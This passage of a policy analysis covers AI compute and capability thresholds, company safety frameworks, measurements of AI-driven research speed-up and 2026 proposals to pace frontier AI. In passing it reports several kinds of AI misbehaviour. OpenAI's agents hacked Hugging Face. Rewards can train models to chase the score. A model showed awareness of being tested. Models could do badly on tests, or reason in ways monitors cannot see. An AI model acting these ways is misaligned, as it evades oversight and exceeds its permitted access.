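The reply therefore justifies releasing only some capabilities from oversight. A regulator who relied on it would have to check, for each kind of harm, whether the defences were in place, and a threshold at one tenth of the leader's compute doesn't include that check. In 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, came closer to such a check when it advised the government to monitor specific risks from open models and the capability gap between open and closed ones, and to compare these indicators with set thresholds when deciding whether to change its policy. A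 shrinking gap would then be a warning that defenders had less time.

### Who measures the leader

A relative threshold can be applied only if someone knows how much compute the leading model used. Epoch AI's May 2026 data gives no training compute for the newest closed models, and outside guesses for Anthropic's largest models range from 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. A threshold at one tenth of the largest run could therefore be anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Depending on the undisclosed figure, a start-up planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could be regulated or exempt.

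The regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish a threshold once a year. But if the threshold is known to be one tenth of the leader's compute, publishing it reveals the leader's compute. Rounding the number would protect the secret a little. The threshold would also be out of date for most of the year. If the leader's compute grows 4.5-fold in a year, a threshold that starts at a tenth of it ends the year at a forty-fifth, and so covers more models than intended. Auditors would need to check the figures, since a leader that will be regulated anyway may understate its compute to get a lower threshold that also covers its rivals.

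Measuring capability avoids some of these problems, because outsiders can test a released model. A threshold set ten ECI points behind the leader would have covered Kimi K2.6, which was about eight points behind OpenAI's best model in April 2026. However, Epoch AI's range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than ten points, so a developer near the threshold could reasonably dispute whether its model was covered. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found some abilities are getting harder to measure. The true leader may also be a model that only its developer has seen.

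The US government's voluntary review of new models uses partly secret criteria. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The government hasn't published the framework that followed in August, but Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly.

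Keeping such tests secret is reasonable, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them. But secrecy also means that a company can't tell in advance whether the framework covers its model, and outsiders can't tell whether last year's dangerous capability still counts. A threshold set at a fixed level of hacking ability would keep older models covered as long as they remained dangerous, while a "state-of-the-art" test would drop them as the leading model improved. The secrecy does less harm while the reviews are voluntary than it would if companies faced penalties.

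The framework also leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering extending it to open models. Open followers are easier to measure than closed leaders because anyone can download and test them, but outsiders can do this only after release, when it is too late for a pre-release review.

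## Company safety frameworks: re-testing after each gain and thresholds for faster research

An AI company knows how much computation its own models used and how well its unreleased models perform, so it can use triggers that an outside regulator would struggle to apply. Since 2023, the leading companies have built such triggers into their safety frameworks, the voluntary policies that set out when a model needs more testing or stronger protection. Early versions called for new tests each time a model had improved by a set multiple. Later versions added thresholds for the speed of AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met one of these thresholds.

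### New tests after each gain

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and whenever effective compute had risen fourfold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for new tests after a twofold rise in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

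These are increment triggers. The table shows how often each would fire under the earlier model's two yearly growth rates, 13.5-fold (steady) and 40.5-fold (accelerated).

| Framework | Step in effective compute | Steady growth | Accelerated growth | Calendar limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | Every 6.4 months | Every 4.5 months | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2-fold | Every 3.2 months | Every 2.2 months | None |
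| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | Every 8.3 months | Every 5.8 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4-fold | Every 6.4 months | Every 4.5 months | 6 months |

In the steady case, Anthropic's original three-month interval for re-testing would have passed twice before effective compute had risen fourfold, so the fourfold threshold would have triggered re-testing first only after an unusually large jump. With the later six-month interval, the two triggers nearly coincide, and the threshold is reached first as soon as progress speeds up.

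The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May has the most detailed rule for re-testing. Staff compare each model with the last one that went through full testing. If the new model is at least fourfold ahead in effective compute, or if six months of other improvements have accumulated, they run the full tests, ideally within about a month. Small gains add up because the comparison is with the last fully tested model. If each model improves on its predecessor 1.9-fold, the third is almost sevenfold ahead and triggers full testing, while a fourfold threshold measured only against the predecessor would never be reached.

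Under the policy, a model has *K* times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with *K* times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of material such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. For much the same reason, Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation. A company can accept a less precise measure in its own policy, since a false alarm leads only to a round of tests.

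The calendar limit covers improvements that effective compute leaves out, such as better fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. Anthropic had no way to convert these into effective compute, so it set a limit in months. Relying on elapsed time became a bigger weakness once companies began training reasoning models in late 2024, because more of the progress then came after the first stage of training, where the calendar limit was the policy's only trigger for re-testing.

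The first version of the policy also called for a safety buffer. Tests were supposed to show that a model would need at least six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous capability. The next tests were due after a fourfold rise, which would have left a 1.5-fold margin, or just under two months of steady growth. In its list of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It also finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In October 2024 it dropped the numerical buffer and lengthened the interval between tests to six months, because frequent rounds had left too little time for thorough testing.

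The other companies moved away from fixed multiples too. Google DeepMind promised regular tests of its most powerful models in its February 2025 revision, and OpenAI's April 2025 revision no longer includes the twofold step. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all its deployed models together. One advantage of the multiples was that an outsider could, in principle, check whether a test was late.

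### Thresholds for faster research

In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly advance AI development, because progress might then outrun its ability to test new models. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two. A model would reach "AI R&D-4" if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would treat "AI R&D-5" as met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024, or if the company projected that it would.

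The company estimated the average year as follows:

4.2 (more training compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35-fold

Two such years give 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold. Doubling the speed therefore squares the yearly multiple. Someone who took "twice as fast" to mean doubling the yearly multiple from 35 to 70 would set the threshold at progress only about 20 per cent faster than normal (ln 70 ÷ ln 35 ≈ 1.2).

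The last factor in the estimate, the yearly growth in effective compute from improvements after training, was informal. The threshold would have been about 550-fold if that growth had been twofold, and about 2,200-fold if it had been fourfold.

OpenAI set a much higher threshold for speed. In its April 2025 framework, AI self-improvement becomes "critical" if a model produces a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks. The company would have to keep up this pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist.

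The label is accurate, because three months at five times the 2024 pace amount to 15 months of progress at that pace before the speed test is met. The unit is also imprecise, since each company decides what to call a generation. Still, a fivefold speed-up would be much easier to distinguish from ordinary variation than a twofold one.

Anthropic has reworded its speed threshold several times. The February 2026 version depended on whether AI had compressed two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April the company specified that it meant capabilities. Anthropic changed the threshold again before its next Risk Report, according to the contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026).

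Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the current wording, which offers two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, subject to conditions:

- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
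- Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress if it continues.

The automation condition keeps a company from triggering the threshold merely by catching up with a leader. Copying the leader's methods could easily double the company's pace for a year, but that would be weak evidence that AI was doing its research.

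Doubling the pace of overall progress takes more than doubling what researchers get done. Under Anthropic's 2025 estimate, algorithms and later improvements together contributed about an 8.4-fold gain a year. If compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, they would have to contribute almost 300-fold a year to double the overall pace, or advance about 2.7 times as fast on a log scale. Cotra (2026) arrives at a similar 2.5 to 3 times in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

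Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't supply. Cotra reasons that if labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so algorithms improving two to three times as fast would require labour to be about four to nine times as fast. The labour speed-up would need to be higher by now, perhaps ten times, because the company has used up easy ideas faster. But the result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. For a 2.7-fold speed-up in algorithms, researchers would have to work about 4 times as fast if that weight is 0.7, and about 27 times as fast if it is 0.3.

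### Measuring the speed-up in 2026

Anthropic measures its pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the April 2026 system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview, it compared how fast the scores had risen before and after a chosen date. The later rate was 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on the date chosen.

Suppose a company releases a model every four months, each scoring 5 points more than the last, then releases one that scores 15 points more. If the recent period starts with the previous model, the pace of progress has tripled. If it starts a year before the latest model, the company has gained 25 points instead of the usual 15, so the pace has risen by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's published range includes values above and below two, so the choice of breakpoint alone could decide whether the pace had doubled.

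In the same month, Epoch AI reported acceleration in three of four capability measures. It fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later results. Several accelerating curves did well on any one measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training, so the acceleration may be narrower than it looks. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

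In May, METR criticised Anthropic's argument, in its February Risk Report, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Part of the evidence came from a staff survey, which METR thought too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More importantly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted that the Risk Report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

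By August, Anthropic was estimating the speed-up directly. Its public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97.

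METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The available figures could not settle the question, because with any realistic margin of error, an estimate of 1.97 is consistent with a true value either above or below 2.

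In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated that the speed-up was at least 1.5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites this figure and a later one of about 1.7 from the system card for a Haiku model.

The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models (released and unreleased), computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other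 causes had probably contributed in late 2025.

| 2026 | Speed (earlier pace = 1) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | 1.86 to 4.28 | Anthropic's index, depending on the breakpoint |
| August | Below 2 | Anthropic's public Risk Report |
| August | 1.97 | METR's calculation from the private version |
| September | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 |
| November | 1.9 | METR, using Anthropic's index |
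| November | 1.1 to 2.9 | METR, with other ways of analysing the index |
| November | 1.4 | METR, including other developers' models |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, and that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

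Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could help competitors. Including internal scores for unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Those scores also make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, which Mowshowitz notes one could argue from the released models alone. A regulator who relied on public scores would have seen the speed-up later and less clearly than the company did.

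### Scale and baseline

Judging whether progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. Suppose the longest task that a model can complete grows from one hour to 8 hours in one year and to 64 hours in the next. The second year's gain is eight times the first in hours, but each year contains three doublings. Researchers normally count doublings for such tasks, and the threshold based on effective compute uses a similar scale.

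Capability indexes have a milder version of the problem. Epoch AI rescaled its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. It could have chosen any other two numbers, which would have changed the points gained per year but not the ratio of one year's gain to another's. A rule is therefore safer if it uses this ratio instead of a number of points. But the ratio accurately compares progress in the two years only if the step from 130 to 140 is as large a gain in capability as the step from 150 to 160, which is an unproven assumption of the statistical model behind the index.

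Models can also exceed what a test can measure. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of METR's tests. If companies keep improving their models past that limit, the measured rate of improvement falls towards zero and a trigger based on that rate stops working.

The choice of baseline causes more practical trouble. A moving baseline, such as the average of the last two years, comes to include any lasting acceleration. If progress doubles in speed and stays there, the trigger turns off after two years, even though research is still moving twice as fast as before. A fixed baseline keeps the trigger on, but it soon describes a much smaller industry that used different methods.

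Anthropic's current policy avoids the moving baseline by comparing the pace of progress with the pace before AI helped much. It also requires a comparison with how fast progress would be today without AI, which nobody can observe once every researcher is using AI. The two results can differ. On METR's figures, the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that rise, the pace without AI would be about 1.18, and AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast. On this simple reading, Anthropic was close to a doubling by the historical comparison but well short of one by the comparison with progress today without AI.

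Another choice is whose progress to measure. The 2025 policy referred to the world's most capable model, whoever had made it, but METR's main estimate covers Anthropic alone. When METR included all developers' models, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that the company may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

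Choosing examples can have the same effect as choosing a baseline. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete has been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months previously. It illustrates this with three Anthropic models. They went from tasks of about four minutes to an hour and a half in one year, more than a 22-fold rise, and to 12 hours in the next, an eightfold rise. Taken alone, those three models suggest that progress slowed. Three models are weak evidence about a trend, but a company under pressure to show a slowdown could choose examples like these.

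### How long it takes to detect a doubling

Suppose an index normally rises 15.5 points a year, close to the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a regulator wants to know whether that rate has doubled. In three months the index should rise about 3.9 points at the normal rate and 7.8 at double the rate, so the regulator has to detect a difference of about 3.9 points.

If each score has a standard error of 2 points, its 95 per cent range extends about 4 points either way. The gain is the difference between two scores, so its standard error is larger, at 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points. The last two columns show how often the regulator would be wrong if it declared a doubling whenever the measured gain was closer to the doubled figure than to the normal one. This error rate is the same whether the true speed is normal or doubled.

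| Months between scores | Normal gain | Doubled gain | Wrong, standard error of 2 points | Wrong, standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 25% | 32% |
| 6 | 7.8 | 15.5 | 9% | 18% |
| 9 | 11.6 | 23.3 | 2% | 9% |
| 12 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 0.3% | 3% |

A quarterly test would raise a false alarm about one time in four. Over a year at normal speed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about two in three, assuming the tests are independent. The larger error is realistic for some models, since Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 was 148 to 159.

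Part of the error comes from the benchmarks themselves and affects both scores alike, so it cancels out, which makes the real error smaller than the table suggests. But the regulator also has to estimate the normal speed, and companies release models irregularly, so a quarter might contain two new models or none. Scoring more models helps only slightly. Six evenly spaced over a year, instead of one at each end, reduce the standard error of the yearly rate from 2.8 points to 2.4.

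Reliably detecting acceleration takes most of a year, during which a company at double speed would make nearly two years' worth of progress. A level threshold is much quicker. If a rule applies from a score of 160, an error of 4 points shifts the date it takes effect by about three months. One way around the delay is to let a weak early sign of acceleration trigger only light duties at first, such as extra reporting, so that a false alarm in one quarter would do little harm.

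One advantage of rates over levels is that some errors push every score in the same direction, which makes the level wrong but doesn't change the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's estimates of how long a task different models can complete, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

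### Counting automation directly

Capability scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company could instead measure how much of that research AI is doing. *When AI builds itself* contains several such measures.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | More than 80%, May |
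| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024 level) | 8, second quarter |
| Staff's own estimate of their output | 1 (without AI) | About 4, March |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3-fold, May 2025 | About 52-fold, April |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May |
| Claude's next research step judged better than a human's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April |

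All of these rose, some dramatically, but nobody has agreed how high any of them may go before a company should act. Anthropic's policy has no limit on the share of code that Claude writes, and it is hard to see what one would be based on. The share also becomes less informative as it approaches 100 per cent. If people keep writing the same amount of code, total output is 5 times theirs when AI writes 80 per cent of it, 10 times at 90 per cent and 20 times at 95 per cent, so the last few percentage points cover most of the growth.

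The amount of code has no upper limit, but Anthropic concedes that an eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another, which matters because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and climbed during 2025.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from this figure how much coding agents have raised the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that the agents alone have more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagree, and the new code may well not be as good. Anthropic's staff did not all agree about the quality of Claude's code, though many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

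The survey of 130 employees, whose median answer was a fourfold gain in output, is even harder to use. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises basic objections about what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower. According to Cotra, more recent informal reports from staff put the gain at about twelvefold, which is close to the tenfold estimate derived from the capability index. The match is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because the tenfold estimate depends so much on the assumed importance of labour.

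A limit on any of these numbers would also be easy to get around. A company that had to slow down once AI wrote 90 per cent of its code could have engineers paste in the AI's code themselves, or stop merging small automated fixes, without changing how it did research. The numbers are more useful as warnings than as legal triggers, because a company gains little by distorting a number that has no consequences.

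### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show how its view changed within about two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

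The policy allows this, because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. The best argument for including expectations is that, given the delay in the table above, a company that waits for scores to confirm a doubling will add safeguards only after the research they were meant to cover. Zinner makes this argument but also points out that a forecast is harder to check than a score. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. It also kept METR from publishing forecasts that the reviewers had seen.

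Forecasts of acceleration have also been wrong recently. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A company with a strong reason to avoid new duties could sincerely make a similar forecast and stay below the threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for forecasting a larger speed-up, although the declaration was less burdensome than it would have been under the earlier policy.

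Under its 2025 policy, if the speed threshold had been met, Anthropic would have had to have at least security good enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing its models and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Under the current policy, the company plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and carry out ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". After declaring the threshold met, it told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

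Competition explains much of this caution. Even the 2025 policy had a footnote making an exception for it. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the total danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

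## Proposals of 2026 to limit the pace of frontier AI

A company that won't slow down alone may agree to slow down if its rivals do too. In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to propose ways to arrange this. They largely agreed that somebody should be able to control the pace, but disagreed on what to limit.

### The letter and the meaning of pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the programmer Simon Willison, its 1,324 signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop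 tools for pacing AI development.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused the company's model training after the hack and later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

The letter doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes a pause, which stops progress and restarts it later, from pacing, which means choosing how fast progress goes and going faster when security and institutions can cope. Leicht complains that nobody has said how pacing would work, so supporters and opponents argue about different things. *How to pace the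 US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level gets built in a given jurisdiction. This definition includes a temporary pause, the first of the paper's four proposed options.

In September, the main sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework themselves, with independent verification, because AI progress would probably move faster than government (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The sponsors left the choice of measure to the companies.

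### Common limits on pretraining loss

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed pretraining loss as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale. A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely options.

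Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. The limits would restrict the level a company can reach, but not how fast it gets there. A company could move from one limit to the next in a week, and it wouldn't have to stop there if researchers had already reached the next milestone. If they never reached that milestone, the limit would be permanent.

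Loss has some advantages over training compute. Better pretraining algorithms lower the loss directly, so a company can't escape the limit by training more efficiently. Loss also sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and is available before the later stages of training, according to the summary of Pachocki's case in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 机器之心.

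Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased model. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

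Such a change would greatly affect how long a ladder lasts. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and OpenAI's unreleased model from November has 0.732. If these were two neighbouring rungs, OpenAI would take about 16 months to move between them at the old rate, but just over two months at the new one. Safety researchers who had planned on the old rate would have about a seventh of the time they expected before companies reached the next rung and were waiting for them.

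The sevenfold figure is less certain than it looks because the second line covers only about nine months and OpenAI's sample of unseen text is small, as the company acknowledges. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the researcher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer Jared Kaplan published on 4 December, has steepened less. The two companies' losses aren't directly comparable, because they tested on different text, but the amount each curve has steepened can be compared. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for the company's strongest internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year. With released models only, the last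 value is 0.237, for Fable 5.2, so the fall since April is about half as large.

Anthropic's loss has recently been falling about twice as fast as before if unreleased models are counted, and the acceleration is smaller if only released models are. This rough calculation uses only the first and last points of each period. A common limit would have to cover internal models, as Pachocki's wording does. Otherwise, a company could be well past the limit before anyone outside knew.

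The companies would also need a common test. Loss is difficult to compare between companies because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens and on the kind of text it was trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the difference in tokenization, but a shared test on code might still favour a company that trained on more code.

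### What loss leaves out

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but gives three reasons not to rely on it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The table uses figures 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

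| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, which is about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period: the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

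Larsen and colleagues accept this point but see it as a reason to add other limits rather than to reject this one. They also think it plausible that further training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a company could reach the capability that worries supporters of pacing without crossing a loss limit.

Kaplan's second reason is that a company can make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers pay for useful models and don't care about pretraining loss. But to get a low score on a capability index, a company has to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors have a better chance of catching that lie. Larsen and colleagues add that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company could have good reasons for changing its training objective in a way that worsens its loss. They would want competent technical auditors and a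 reasonable third party to judge disputes, and note that Pachocki didn't name such a party.

The third reason is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can train a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. As evidence, Kaplan gives misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, from automated audits of four models that went through later training in the same period. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

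The audits of these four models are weak support for the claim. They compare models with larger and smaller pretrained bases, but the worry is about a small base with much more reinforcement learning, which the audits don't test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

OpenAI found, however, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the AI systems doing the monitoring improve too, and judges the reinforcement learning route more dangerous overall. Both companies may be right about the direction of these effects, but neither has published a way to compare their size.

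### Several measures and a waiting period

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how involved people remain. Chan and colleagues, in their September paper on an intelligence explosion, cite one such measure from Anthropic, the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

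A capability index includes gains from better algorithms at every stage of training. This matters a great deal if Kaplan is right that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier with runs below 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the speed of its research. But a company can measure the finished model's capability only after training it. Loss could help predict whether a model will exceed a limit, and the index could then show whether it did. If the companies used several measures, they would also have to decide whether to stop a model when it crosses one limit or only when it crosses all of them.

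Anthropic has also proposed making companies wait before they use a new model to improve the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, includes this requirement among five principles for legislation. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days and apply to models with significantly greater capabilities. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

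A waiting period limits how often a cycle of self-improvement can repeat. If each generation of models had to wait 90 days before helping to build its successor, there could be about four cycles a year, compared with 26 with a 14-day wait. The rule doesn't limit how much a model can improve in one cycle, but it gets stricter as progress speeds up. A model that is 90 days old is about 3.5 index points behind when progress is 14 points a year, and 7 points behind at twice that pace.

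Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate the delays. A 60- to 90-day wait for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but the ranking makes sense because a company that stops one training run can spend the time preparing a better one.

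### A cap on research computing

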